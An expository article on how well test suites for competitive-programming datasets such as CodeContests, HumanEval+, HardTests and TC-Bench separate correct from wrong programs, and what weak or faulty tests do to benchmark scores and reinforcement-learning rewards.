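When Li and colleagues built CodeContests in 2022, they checked how many of the programs that passed its tests were correct. They had a one-billion-parameter model attempt the problems many times, chose 50 problems it had apparently solved, and read one accepted program for each. They did the same for APPS and for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks. The table splits the faulty programs into those that give wrong answers and those that give correct answers too slowly. The slow share is the difference between two figures in the paper.

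| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong answers | Correct but too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 10% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 26% |
| CodeContests, after adding tests and filtering | 203.7 | 4% | 42% |

The third column, which the paper calls a false positive rate, is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, whereas Cai and colleagues' $\rho_0$ is the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, therefore rose in CodeContests from 38% to 96% if slow programs count as correct, and from 12% to 54% if they count as wrong, as they do in a contest.

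Two changes produced the fall from 62% to 4%. Li and colleagues generated up to 200 new tests per problem by making small random changes to existing inputs, such as raising or lowering a number or swapping characters in a string. They kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or where those tests all had the same output. Without this second change, a program that always prints YES could pass a problem whose tests all have that answer. The audit did not measure the two changes separately, so the fall can't be attributed to the new tests alone.

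With 50 programs per dataset, 4% means two programs, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, still far below 62%. Comparisons between datasets are weaker because the number of attempts per problem differed, from 200 for HumanEval to 10,000 for APPS and a million for CodeContests. More attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass, so HumanEval's 30% after only 200 attempts at much easier problems is not evidence that its tests were better than those of APPS. The rates are also probably higher than they would be for programs that people submit, since people make fewer attempts.

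The 4% also applies only to the validation problems. Li and colleagues did not apply the filter to the CodeContests training problems, which averaged 79 generated tests, compared with 190 for the validation problems. Wrong programs therefore probably pass more often on the training problems than in the audit.

The new tests removed mostly wrong programs, so the share of slow ones rose from 26% to 42%. Small changes to an input barely change its size. Changing a 3 to a 4 in a list of eight values still leaves eight values, which the quadratic program also finishes instantly. Codeforces had cut off the long tests, so Li and colleagues had few large inputs to start from. When Chambon and colleagues timed the original tests for the problems they used in training, the average was 0.088 seconds, and 99% took less than half a second. They had to generate much larger inputs to tell fast programs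 from slow ones.

Newer and better test suites let wrong programs through too. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, where many of the problems come from. LeetCode's judge found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% for hard ones. Official contest tests do better but still miss bugs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), an AI coding agent examined 20,375 accepted submissions and found legal inputs that break 589 of them (2.9%). Four more agents raised the total to 906. These are minimum figures, since the agents may have missed bugs.

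### The effect on benchmark scores

Weak tests also distort comparisons between models. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to existing benchmarks. For each HumanEval task, ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs, and EvalPlus altered these slightly to produce many more. It then compared each model's program with a reference solution on every input. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.

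One of the programs they caught was supposed to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. On the original small inputs, the elements happened to come out in the right order.

GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, which is 20 fewer tasks out of 164. Across the 26 models in the study, the largest relative drop was 19.3% in pass@1 and 28.9% in the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The ranking also changed. On the original tests, ChatGPT and the open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama both scored 73.2%, ahead of another open model, Phind-CodeLlama, at 71.3%. With the extra tests, ChatGPT fell to 63.4%, below WizardCoder-CodeLlama at 64.6% and Phind-CodeLlama at 67.1%. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, is still in use, for example in *Compound Prompt Constraints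 in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One was meant to check whether a date is valid, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject 31 December 1999. None of the original tests revealed this error. Using that solution to compute expected outputs for new tests would have made every correct program fail on such a date, so the team rewrote all the reference solutions first.

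### Why more tests of the same kind add little

Three well-chosen tests catch all three wrong programs for the largest-block problem, but a thousand random tests added to the five small ones would probably catch none of them. If each random test is a list of 20 values between −10 and 10, with positive and negative values equally likely, the program that starts at 0 fails only when all 20 values are negative. This happens about once in a million lists ($2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$), so a thousand tests have about a 0.1% chance of catching the program. They would never catch the other two, because a list of 20 values takes no noticeable time to process and its total can't exceed 200.

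Ma and colleagues describe this effect with an approximate formula. Suppose an average test catches a wrong program with probability $\bar p$, and the results of different tests have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$. Then $n$ tests are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones, and the chance of catching the program is roughly $1 - (1 - \bar p)^{n_{\text{eff}}}$. If both $\bar p$ and $\bar\rho$ are 0.1, a hundred tests are worth about nine independent ones and catch the program 62% of the time. A thousand tests raise that to 65%, which is about the limit. A hundred truly independent tests would catch it more than 99.9% of the time.

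The formula makes most sense as an average over many wrong programs. For any one program, each random input is another chance to expose a bug, so enough of them will eventually catch any bug they can trigger. Across programs, however, random tests repeatedly catch the same crude mistakes and almost never catch the subtle ones. When Ma and colleagues ran random tests on real wrong submissions to 1,840 recent contest problems, the share of submissions caught levelled off below 100%, as the formula predicts.

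Liu and colleagues also asked how many of their 764 tests they needed. They searched for a small subset that ran the same parts of the code, caught the same planted bugs and rejected the same wrong programs from other models. About 16 tests per task brought GPT-4's score down to 78.0%, close to its 76.2% on the full suite. Tests chosen only to run the same parts of the code left the score at 86.0%. The largest-block problem shows why, since a single small test can run every line of a program that starts at 0 without revealing the mistake.

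The way test suites are produced often limits their variety. He et al. describe an AtCoder problem with two size parameters, for which a language model wrote 16 tests. Neither parameter went above 5 in any of them, whereas another method produced inputs of up to 100,000. The model also had to write the expected outputs, so it kept to cases small enough to work out reliably. Its tests did include some very large values, so it could produce one kind of extreme case, but inputs this small can't test a program's speed.

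### How one bad test can spoil a problem

Many training runs give a reward of 1 only if a program passes every test. Under that rule, one wrong expected output means that every correct program gets 0. If the model samples eight rollouts for such a problem and all are correct, all eight get 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

An incorrect test can do more harm when some of the rollouts are wrong. Suppose the suite for the largest-block problem consists of the five small tests and the empty list with an expected output of 0. Six of the eight rollouts are correct but fail on the empty list, and the other two wrongly start their best sum at 0 and pass every test. The two wrong programs each get an advantage of +1.73 and the six correct ones each get −0.58, so the update makes the bug more likely.

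Adding tests therefore carries a risk, because each one may be wrong. *X-Coder* (2026), which uses model-written problems and tests for training, reports an error rate of 5.27% per test. If errors were independent, a suite of 20 tests would have a 34% chance ($0.9473^{20}$) of containing none, and a suite of 100 would have a chance under 1%. Errors probably cluster in certain problems, which would leave more suites error-free than this calculation suggests. *X-Coder* also rewards the fraction of tests passed, so one bad test lowers a correct program's score slightly instead of reducing it to zero. In CodeContests, Wang and colleagues found only 67.1% of the generated tests to be valid. An invalid test does not always make correct programs fail, since many of them may still produce the same output.

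Finding bad tests is difficult because a failure does not show what went wrong. When a previously accepted program fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the program may have been wrong all along, or the problem may be unsuitable for automatic judging. Chambon and colleagues dealt with all three possibilities when they reworked CodeContests. They removed tests that made too many programs crash or time out, relabelled programs that the new tests contradicted, and dropped problems that had few correct solutions left or too many false positives. They kept 2,723 of the original 12,275 problems.

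## Measuring a test suite against known programs

Builders can judge a test suite directly by running it on programs from a contest archive whose verdicts are already known and counting how often the suite agrees. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a suite as a binary classifier, a procedure that sorts items into two classes. Each program falls into one of four groups.

| | Suite accepts | Suite rejects |
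|---|---|---|
| Correct program | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Wrong program | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Three rates summarise the counts:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{TNR} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of correct programs that the suite accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong programs that it rejects. If a suite accepts 95 of 100 correct programs and 20 of 100 wrong ones, its TPR is 95%, its TNR is 80% and its precision is 95/115, or about 83%.

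A correct program should pass every legal test that has the right expected output. A low true positive rate (TPR) therefore usually points to a fault in the suite, such as illegal inputs, wrong outputs, a missing checker or a time limit that is too tight. A low true negative rate (TNR) usually means the tests are too small or too similar to expose mistakes. Low precision can have the same cause, but it can also mean few of the programs were correct.

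Neither TPR nor TNR means much on its own. A suite with no tests, for example, accepts every program and so has a TPR of 100%. HardTests compares its method with SymPrompt, which has a language model write tests that run as many paths through a program as possible. On 163 programs written by GPT-4o, the SymPrompt tests had the higher TPR, 94.7% against 90.7%. But only 62.3% of the programs they accepted were correct, against 95.8% for the HardTests method.

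When a program has to pass every test, an extra test can only turn an acceptance into a rejection. Adding tests therefore never lowers TNR and never raises TPR, and a builder has to weigh the gain in one against the loss in the other. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, small inputs written directly by a language model gave a recall of 92.3% and a precision of 42.4% on programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. Adding inputs from generator programs raised precision to 79.2% and lowered recall by only 0.6 points.

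### Why hard problems get the worst rewards

Precision matters most to someone training a model, because it is the share of rewarded programs that deserve the reward. It depends on the suite and also on $p$, the share of rollouts that are correct:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

Suppose a suite has a TPR and a TNR of 0.9, and the model writes 1,000 rollouts.

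| Correct rollouts | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The suite has the same TPR and TNR in all three rows. In the last row, about five in six rewards go to wrong programs because wrong programs far outnumber correct ones. Accepting every correct program (a TPR of 1) would raise precision only to 17%, whereas raising TNR to 0.99 would bring it to 65%. On easy problems, the suite's rejections are unreliable instead. If 900 of the 1,000 rollouts are correct, the suite rejects 90 correct programs and 90 wrong ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes.

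A group of eight wrong rollouts should provide no training signal. But if each has a 10% chance of passing the tests, at least one passes in 57% of such groups ($1 - 0.9^8$). When exactly one passes, that wrong rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

That calculation treats errors as independent, which they aren't, so suites with the same average TNR of 90% can affect training very differently. If nine suites in ten were perfect and the tenth accepted everything, the average would be 90%, and the tenth problem would have no effect on training. A suite that catches most bugs but always misses one does more harm, because it rewards programs with that bug while rejecting most other incorrect programs.

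He and colleagues found that precision can fall sharply on harder problems. They used difficulty levels from the Chinese contest site Luogu and grouped everything from level 4 upwards. On programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the precision of HardTests was 95% at level 1 and 56% at level 4 and above. The precision of TACO's tests fell from 96% to 18%. On GPT-4o's programs for the same hard problems, precision was 82% for HardTests and 63% for TACO. GPT-4o presumably solves more of these problems, which raises precision without any change to the tests. It may also make different mistakes.

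### Grading CodeContests problem by problem

Wang and colleagues measured the original CodeContests tests and their own replacement, CodeContests+, on the same problems. They sampled up to 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions for each problem and kept the 10,166 problems that had at least ten of each, for a total of 1.72 million submissions. Each submission ran on about 200 tests, so the experiment took more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores.

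In the original dataset, more than 4,000 problems had a TPR of at most 0.1 and a TNR of at least 0.9. Their test suites rejected almost every program, right or wrong. By TNR alone, these suites would rank among the best in the collection, but they are useless for training because a correct solution almost never earns a reward. Wang and colleagues trace the failures to invalid tests and to the lack of checkers for problems with several correct answers.

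A problem qualified if both rates reached a given threshold, such as 0.9. The 5x version of CodeContests+, which runs each command for generating tests five times with different random seeds, had nearly twice as many qualifying problems as the original CodeContests, with about the same number of tests per problem. The 1x version, with a quarter as many tests, had over 80% more qualifying problems than the original. Most of the gain therefore came from better tests and checkers, and a smaller part from running more tests.

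The dataset includes both rates for every problem, so users can set their own thresholds. The rates are less reliable for problems with few archived programs. Suppose a suite would accept 80% of all the correct programs people might write. It has a 38% chance of passing a threshold of 0.9 if it is measured on ten of them, because it only has to accept nine. The chance is under 1% if it is measured on a hundred.

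### Several suites on one pool of programs

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *CodeContests-O*. This dataset is another version of CodeContests, with tests that GPT-5 wrote and then revised up to three times after seeing which archived programs they misjudged. The evaluation used the whole pool of about 11 million submissions, roughly a third of them correct.

| Test suite | Tests per problem | TPR | TNR |
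|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 96 | 85.18% | 81.52% |
| CodeContests+ 1x | 25 | 85.68% | 86.03% |
| CodeContests+ 3x | 62 | 85.05% | 88.82% |
| CodeContests+ 5x | 97 | 83.84% | 89.35% |
| HardTests | 39 | 68.06% | 89.17% |
| CodeContests-O before revision | not given | 86.04% | 89.42% |
| CodeContests-O after three revisions | 40 | 89.37% | 90.89% |

(The number of tests for HardTests comes from He and colleagues.)

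In the three CodeContests+ rows, TNR rises and TPR falls as tests are added, as expected. Going from 62 to 97 tests raised TNR by half a point and lowered TPR by more than a point. In CodeContests-O, both rates rose with each revision. This was possible because GPT-5 could replace bad tests and repair the checker as well as add tests.

CodeContests-O has the highest TPR and TNR, but the size of its lead depends on which dataset it is compared with. It is 4.2 percentage points ahead of the original CodeContests on TPR and 9.4 ahead on TNR. It is 5.5 points ahead of CodeContests+ 5x on TPR but only 1.5 ahead on TNR, though it uses less than half as many tests. GPT-5 was supposed to keep revising until a problem reached a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 90%, up to a limit of three revisions. CodeContests-O's average TPR of 89.37% means that many problems never reached the target.

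These figures can't be compared with those of Wang and colleagues. If 4,000 of their 10,166 problems had a TPR of 0.1 or less, the average for the original CodeContests could be no higher than about 65%, even if every other suite accepted every correct program. The table gives 85%. Checkers may explain the difference, because the original CodeContests had none, and Cai, Zhu and colleagues report that using a checker raised TPR for every dataset they compared. They also discarded supposedly correct programs that failed the public tests, which may have raised the average. The averaging method may matter too, because an average over programs gives more weight to popular problems than an average over problems does, and the paper doesn't specify which it used.

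### The disputed figure for HardTests

The 68.06% for HardTests is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' own results, since recall and TPR are the same quantity. They had three models write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems, and took ten human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Programs written by | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
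|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% / 79.0% | 51.6% / 86.0% | 79.2% / 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2% / 78.9% | 61.8% / 89.6% | 81.5% / 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% / 75.4% | 84.7% / 89.0% | 93.2% / 96.5% |
| People | 81.5% / 80.8% | 77.9% / 86.3% | 79.1% / 93.0% |

One team found that HardTests accepts 93% of correct human-written programs, and the other found 68%. Cai, Zhu and colleagues suggest that HardTests filters out valid solutions because it specialises too much in edge cases. But a correct program passes any legal test, however unusual, if the expected output is right and the program has enough time, so edge cases alone can't explain the rejections.

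Missing checkers are a likely cause, since 25.4% of the HardTests problems need one. Running HardTests without checkers would lower a recall of 93% to about 69% if every correct program for those problems failed. Some of those programs would still match the reference output, so missing checkers would probably explain only part of the gap. The CodeContests-O paper does not mention which checkers it used for HardTests.

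The two studies also covered different problems. HardTests probably has no tests for some CodeContests problems, since its process failed on 18% of the problems it attempted. Counting a missing test suite as a rejection would lower TPR and raise TNR. Dropping those problems would avoid this, but the paper doesn't mention how it handled them.

The two evaluations also used different programs. The HardTests paper took its human submissions from a collection of Python programs, while the CodeContests pool mixes several languages. HardTests deliberately includes very large inputs, so correct programs that ran close to the time limit could have failed in the second evaluation if it used a slower machine or a stricter limit. Neither paper measures this effect.

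Averaging is a weaker explanation. He and colleagues give equal weight to four difficulty bands, but their recall on human programs was at least 89% in every band, so no reweighting could bring the average down to 68%.

The team's choice of programs to label probably doesn't explain it either, though that choice does affect the other figures. To label model-written programs, the team submitted to Codeforces only 5% of those on which TACO, CodeContests and HardTests agreed and 50% of those on which they conflicted. If the three suites agreed on 900 programs and conflicted on 100, this would select about 45 and 50, raising the share of conflicts from 10% to 53%. Unless the team made a correction that the paper doesn't mention, its figures describe a sample in which disputed programs are overrepresented. But correct programs that every suite accepts would be underrepresented in such a sample,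 so the reported recall is more likely to be too low than too high.

AtCoder provides a cleaner check because He and colleagues could run every program on the official tests. On 500 AtCoder problems, HardTests suites written with GPT-4o had a recall of at least 97% at each of four difficulty levels. The 68% figure is therefore weak evidence that the tests themselves are faulty, at least until someone repeats the larger evaluation with HardTests' own checkers.

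The same AtCoder experiment also compared language models as test writers. At the hardest of the four levels, tests by Claude 4 Sonnet had higher precision than tests by GPT-4o (93.2% against 84.2%) but slightly lower recall. A smaller experiment, on 165 AtCoder problems with 50 programs each, used no human reference solutions. Instead, He and colleagues had a model write a slow but simple solution to compute the outputs. The resulting tests rejected 82% of wrong programs, compared with 68% for tests from AceCoder, an earlier method in which a model writes inputs and outputs directly. Both sets of tests accepted about 97% to 98% of correct programs.

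### Human mistakes and model mistakes

Archived submissions were written by people, but in training the suite will judge programs written by a model. In He and colleagues' data, 14.9% of wrong human programs failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 30.0% of wrong programs written by the three models. A suite with too few large inputs will therefore miss a larger share of wrong programs in training than it does among human submissions.

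Two test suites can rank differently on human-written programs than on model-written ones. On programs by the 7-billion-parameter model, HardTests had 18 points higher precision than TACO's tests. On human programs, TACO's tests had two points higher precision, although they rejected many more correct programs. A builder with only the human programs could reasonably have concluded that TACO's tests were stricter.

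The share of wrong programs that a test suite catches also depends on which model wrote them. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a project at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, had three models write eight programs for each CodeContests problem. Its tests rejected 90.7% of the wrong programs from a 7-billion-parameter model, 88.3% from DeepSeek-V3 and 84.3% from DeepSeek-R1. The public tests alone rejected 64.9%, 47.9% and 28.7%, respectively. Stronger models seem to make fewer crude mistakes, so their remaining mistakes are harder to catch.

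The same thing could happen to a single model during training. As the model improves, more of its rollouts are correct, which raises precision, but its remaining errors may become harder to detect, which would lower precision. A TNR measured before training may not hold by the end, so it makes sense to remeasure it on a sample of recent rollouts labeled by a trusted judge.

### When the labels are wrong

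Model-written programs are hard to label well, as *Klear-CodeTest* shows. Fu and colleagues describe labelling a program correct if it passed the public tests, CodeContests' generated tests and their own new tests. By that rule, every correct program passes all three suites, so each suite should have a TPR of exactly 100%, but they report 71.9% for the public tests, 89.1% for the CodeContests tests and 91.4% for their own. Either the labelling differed from this description or the same programs gave different results on different runs. The rule also labels a buggy program correct if all three suites miss its bug, so their overall TNR of 87.8% may be too high. The drop from weaker to stronger models is more believable than the exact levels, and none of these rates can be compared with those for CodeContests-O or HardTests.

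Verdicts from contest sites are better, but at least 2.9% of the accepted submissions examined in the audit by AI coding agents fail on some legal input. If 3% of the "correct" programs in a pool are wrong, a perfect suite rejects them and scores a TPR of 97%, while a weaker suite that misses their bugs scores 100%. Labels of "wrong" can also mislead. A program rejected ten years ago as too slow on the judge's computers may be fast enough today, but accepting it would lower a suite's TNR.

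Wrong labels do more damage when they guide the writing of tests. Under the instructions for revising CodeContests-O, GPT-5 must replace any test that a program labelled correct fails. Such a test is usually faulty, but occasionally it will be the only one good enough to expose a bug that the original judge missed, and the revision will remove it.

### Scoring a suite on the programs that shaped it

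Another weakness of CodeContests-O is that it used the same programs to revise its tests and to score them. The paper describes no held-out programs, which would be used only for scoring. GPT-5 could therefore have written tests that catch particular bugs in these programs but miss most new ones. CodeContests+ and HardTests did not have this advantage, since nobody revised their tests using these programs' results.

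The table shows that this can have only a limited effect. Before any revision, CodeContests-O already had a TPR of 86.04% and a TNR of 89.42%, and the revisions added 3.3 points to TPR and 1.5 to TNR. Even if those gains came entirely from fitting to the pool, the suite would still be about level with CodeContests+ 5x on TNR and 2 points ahead on TPR. Its lead over the original CodeContests is therefore fairly safe, but the evidence that revision improves performance on new programs is weaker.

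A fairer evaluation would use some programs to revise the suite and others to score it. A random split would put nearly identical programs in both groups, because contestants often submit a program, change one line and submit it again. Keeping each contestant's submissions in the same group would help, and so would keeping together programs that fail the same tests.

### Choosing wrong programs that fail in different ways

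Repeated mistakes distort the score even when the labels are right and the programs are new. Suppose an archive for the largest-block problem contains 100 wrong programs. Of these, 97 start the best sum at 0, one takes quadratic time, one uses a 32-bit total, and one both starts the best sum at 0 and uses a 32-bit total. A suite with a single test, containing only negative values, catches 98 of the 100 and so has a TNR of 98%, but it can't detect two of the three mistakes, the quadratic time and the 32-bit total.

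Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, address this with TC-Bench, a benchmark made of a small and varied set of wrong programs for each problem. They record how each wrong program does on the official tests in a binary matrix, with one row per program and one column per test. An entry is 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. For the largest-block problem, the distinct rows might be:

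| Wrong program | All values negative | 200,000 values, all 1 | Total too large for 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best starts at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic time | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 32-bit total | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Starts at 0 and 32-bit total | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the sum of the first and third, so it adds no new pattern. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. This matrix has rank 3, and including all 97 copies of the first program would not change that. TC-Bench keeps a basis, which is a set of wrong programs equal in number to the rank, chosen so that every other row is a combination of theirs. The first three rows form a basis here. A suite with only the all-negative test catches one of these three programs, so its score falls from 98% to 33%.

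A matrix usually has several bases. Replacing the first row with the fourth also gives one, but then two of its programs fail the same test. To avoid such overlap, Luo and colleagues use the Jaccard similarity, here the number of tests that both programs fail divided by the number that at least one of them fails. They look for the basis $\mathcal{I}$ with the lowest average similarity over all pairs of rows $r_i$ and $r_j$:

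$$F(\mathcal{I}) = \frac{1}{\binom{|\mathcal{I}|}{2}} \sum_{i<j} J(r_i, r_j)$$

The average similarity is 0 for the first three rows. If the fourth row replaces the first, one pair has a similarity of 1/2 and the average rises to 1/6. Checking every possible basis would take too long on a real problem, so their algorithm, WrongSelect, starts with a random one. It tries swapping one program in the basis for one outside it, makes the swap that lowers the average most, and continues until no swap lowers it further. It then repeats this from other random bases and keeps the basis with the lowest average.

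Before the search, the team removed programs that failed more than 80% of the tests, since almost any suite would catch them. They also dropped problems in which every wrong program failed the same single test, and problems with a rank below 5. The finished benchmark has 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs, about 11 per problem and less than 2% of the submissions they started from. With so few programs, running a new suite on it takes little compute.

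The rank also limits how many tests a problem needs. If a set of columns forms a basis, every other column is a linear combination of them. A program that passes every test in that set has zeros in those columns and therefore in all the others, so it passes every official test and would not be in the matrix. If the tests are chosen well, a number equal to the rank is therefore enough to catch every wrong program in the matrix. Official suites contain many more tests than they need. He and colleagues randomly removed 60% of the official tests for 500 AtCoder problems, and precision fell by only 0.6 points, compared with 5.9 for HardTests.

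Fewer tests than the rank may also be enough. A list of 200,000 negative values catches both the program that starts at 0 and the quadratic one. Its column in the matrix is the sum of the first two columns, so by Luo and colleagues' reasoning it adds no information for telling the mistakes apart. For a reward, however, it is more useful than either of the first two tests and could replace both, because training only needs to reject wrong programs, not identify their mistakes.

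The rank also doesn't count bugs exactly. Suppose a program with one bug fails tests 1 and 2, a program with another bug fails tests 2 and 3, and a program with both bugs fails all three. Their rows are 110, 011 and 111. None is a linear combination of the others, so the rank is 3 even though there are only two bugs.

Luo and colleagues used TC-Bench to compare five ways of generating tests with 13 language models. They discarded any generated test that one of eight known correct programs failed, so the scores measure only the rejection of wrong programs. They chose those eight from among the fastest because slow programs timed out on difficult but valid tests, which were then discarded. Tests from the best combination, He and colleagues' method with Claude 4, rejected 63% of the wrong programs. The same method with Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, rejected 31%.

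Such scores depend heavily on which wrong programs are used. On 100 of the problems, one method rejected nearly all of the wrong programs in the full pool but only a little over half of those in TC-Bench. Picking 20 wrong programs at random gave almost the same inflated scores as the full pool, because a random sample contains the pool's common mistakes in the same proportions.

TC-Bench includes only C++ submissions that gave a wrong answer, so it leaves out programs that are correct but too slow, which make up a large share of model failures. It also excludes problems with several correct answers, so it can't be used to detect a bad checker. And because the rows of its matrix record failures on official tests, the matrix omits any mistake those tests miss.

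The precision formula uses the share of the model's actual wrong rollouts that the suite rejects. A TNR of 63% on TC-Bench should not be used for that share, because most of those rollouts may contain common mistakes that TC-Bench counts only once. TC-Bench is more useful for finding the mistakes a suite misses. These matter even if they are rare in the archive, because training makes any mistake that earns a reward more common.

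## Generating valid inputs and correct outputs

To make a test case, builders usually start with the input, because a trusted program can then compute the output.

### Three ways to make inputs

Mutation makes small random changes to existing inputs, as Li and colleagues did for CodeContests. It takes little effort, but it can easily break the problem's rules because it doesn't take them into account. On CSES, the input for the largest-block task starts with the number of values in the list. Changing that number from 8 to 9 without adding a value makes the input invalid.

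Other rules apply to the input as a whole. Wang and colleagues use the example of topological sorting, where a program receives items, some of which must come before others, and prints them in an order that meets every requirement. The input must allow at least one such order. If A must come before B and B before C, one random change can add the requirement that C comes before A. No order is then possible, so no output is correct.

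A language model can read the rules, so some builders ask it to write the inputs directly. But a largest-block test with 200,000 large values takes about two million characters, far more than a model normally writes in one answer. Small inputs fit easily, but they can't expose slow programs, and they may still break a rule.

The third way is to have the model write a generator, a short program that prints inputs. A generator can print 200,000 values as easily as 20. It can also guarantee that every input is valid. For topological sorting, it can put the items in a hidden random order and only require earlier items to come before later ones, so at least one valid order always exists.

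Random inputs almost never satisfy some problems' rules. In their instructions to the model, He and colleagues give the example of a problem with up to 100,000 sticks that must not be able to form a polygon, which means that the longest is at least as long as all the others combined. The instructions suggest choosing the longest stick first and then dividing a total no greater than its length among the rest. They also forbid loops that keep drawing random inputs until one is legal, because these might never end.

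In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared directly written inputs with inputs from generators that used CYaRon, a library for making contest data. On problems from CodeContests, known correct solutions had a pass rate of 77.4% on the directly written tests and 87.9% on the generated ones. The instructions for direct writing probably widened the gap, because they asked for edge cases including "empty input", which many problems forbid.

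### How CodeContests+ makes its inputs

Wang and colleagues built CodeContests+ with two agents, which are language models that write programs and correct them after seeing the results. One writes the generator and the other writes the validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem statement. The process runs as follows:

1. The generator agent reads the statement and summarises the limits on the input.
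2. It predicts mistakes that contestants might make and thinks of inputs that would expose them.
3. It writes a generator with options for the size and kind of input.
4. It writes about 20 commands that run the generator with different options, from the smallest inputs to the largest.
5. The validator agent reads the same statement, lists the constraints and writes the validator.
6. The system runs the commands and passes every input to the validator, which reports any broken rule and, where possible, the line that breaks it.
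7. The generator agent reads this report, along with any compilation errors or timeouts, and revises its program and commands. The loop continues until every input passes.

For the largest-block task, the generator could look like this:

```
generate(n, kind):
    if kind is "random":        draw n values from -10^9 to 10^9
    if kind is "all negative":  draw n values from -10^9 to -1
    if kind is "all maximum":   set all n values to 10^9
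    print n on the first line
    print the n values on the second line
```

Two commands are enough to catch all three wrong programs for this task. One generates 200,000 negative values, and the other generates 200,000 values of $10^9$, whose sum overflows a 32-bit integer. The remaining commands would cover mistakes that the agent did not predict.

A matching validator would be:

```
validate(input):
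    read n from the first line
    reject unless n is a whole number from 1 to 200,000
    reject unless the second line has exactly n whole numbers
    for each position i:
        reject and report i unless -10^9 <= value i <= 10^9
    reject if anything follows the second line
    accept
```

Suppose the agent mistypes a limit in the generator and draws values up to $10^{10}$. The validator might report that value 1 is 7,300,000,000 and exceeds the maximum. That is enough to find the mistake, whereas a bare "invalid" could mean that any of the rules was broken.

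The generators use testlib, a library that Codeforces provides for contest problem setters. Its random numbers are the same on every machine, and the system computes the seed from the text of the command, so the same command always produces the same test. To get another random test of the same kind, a user adds a meaningless label to the end of the command, which changes only the seed. A builder can therefore run fewer tests in training, where speed matters, and more in an evaluation.

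A generator's options limit the inputs it can produce. One of the paper's examples is a Codeforces problem about a garden with at most 200 squares, each containing some flowers. A solution must cover squares with concrete so that up to seven important squares are connected and as few flowers as possible die. The agent's generator has a single "type" option, which sets either the number of flowers or the positions of the important squares. It can give every square 1,000 flowers or put the important squares in the corners, but not both in the same input. More random seeds would not help, because the fault is in the generator's design.

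Even so, generated tests can find mistakes that official tests miss. For another Codeforces problem, the system produced an input whose correct answer was 3, but a submission that had passed every official test printed 2.

### Illegal tests and incomplete validators

With validators for every problem, Wang and colleagues could also check the tests in the original CodeContests. Of its 1.18 million generated tests, only 0.79 million (67.1%) passed. Li and colleagues had kept a mutated input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output for it. Such agreement is a poor substitute for checking the input against the problem's constraints, because 30 correct programs can easily agree on an input that is slightly over the size limit.

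Some of the rejected tests may be harmless. The paper's sample validator is strict about spaces and line breaks, so it would reject a test for an extra space at the end of a line, which most programs would ignore. Wang and colleagues do not break down the rejections by cause.

The paper reports that 100% of the CodeContests+ tests are valid. However, the system discards or repairs any input that its own validator rejects, so every remaining test must pass that validator. The true share of valid tests depends on how complete the validators are.

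A validator can fail by crashing or rejecting legal inputs, or by accepting illegal ones. The system can detect the first kind of failure by running the validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which are certainly legal. The agent then uses the sample and the resulting output to correct the validator. This check can't detect a rule the agent overlooked, because a validator missing a rule still accepts every legal input. Wang and colleagues say that they have no automatic way to detect such omissions, and that a small number of illegal tests can get through as a result.

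Their example validator has this fault. In the problem, *Color the Map Extreme*, a program must find the fewest colours needed to paint each map so that neighbouring countries differ. An input may contain at most 35 maps, but the validator doesn't count them, so an input with 500 difficult maps would pass and could make a correct program exceed the time limit. The problem statement also forbids overlapping countries. The validator checks for corners of one country strictly inside another and for borders that cross, so it accepts two identical squares drawn in the same place, because their corners and borders only coincide.

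A builder could look for rules missing from the validator by changing legal inputs so that each breaks one rule, then checking that the validator rejects them. This would expose the missing limit on maps only if whoever wrote the broken inputs had noticed that limit. A different model or a person is more likely to notice it than the model that overlooked it.

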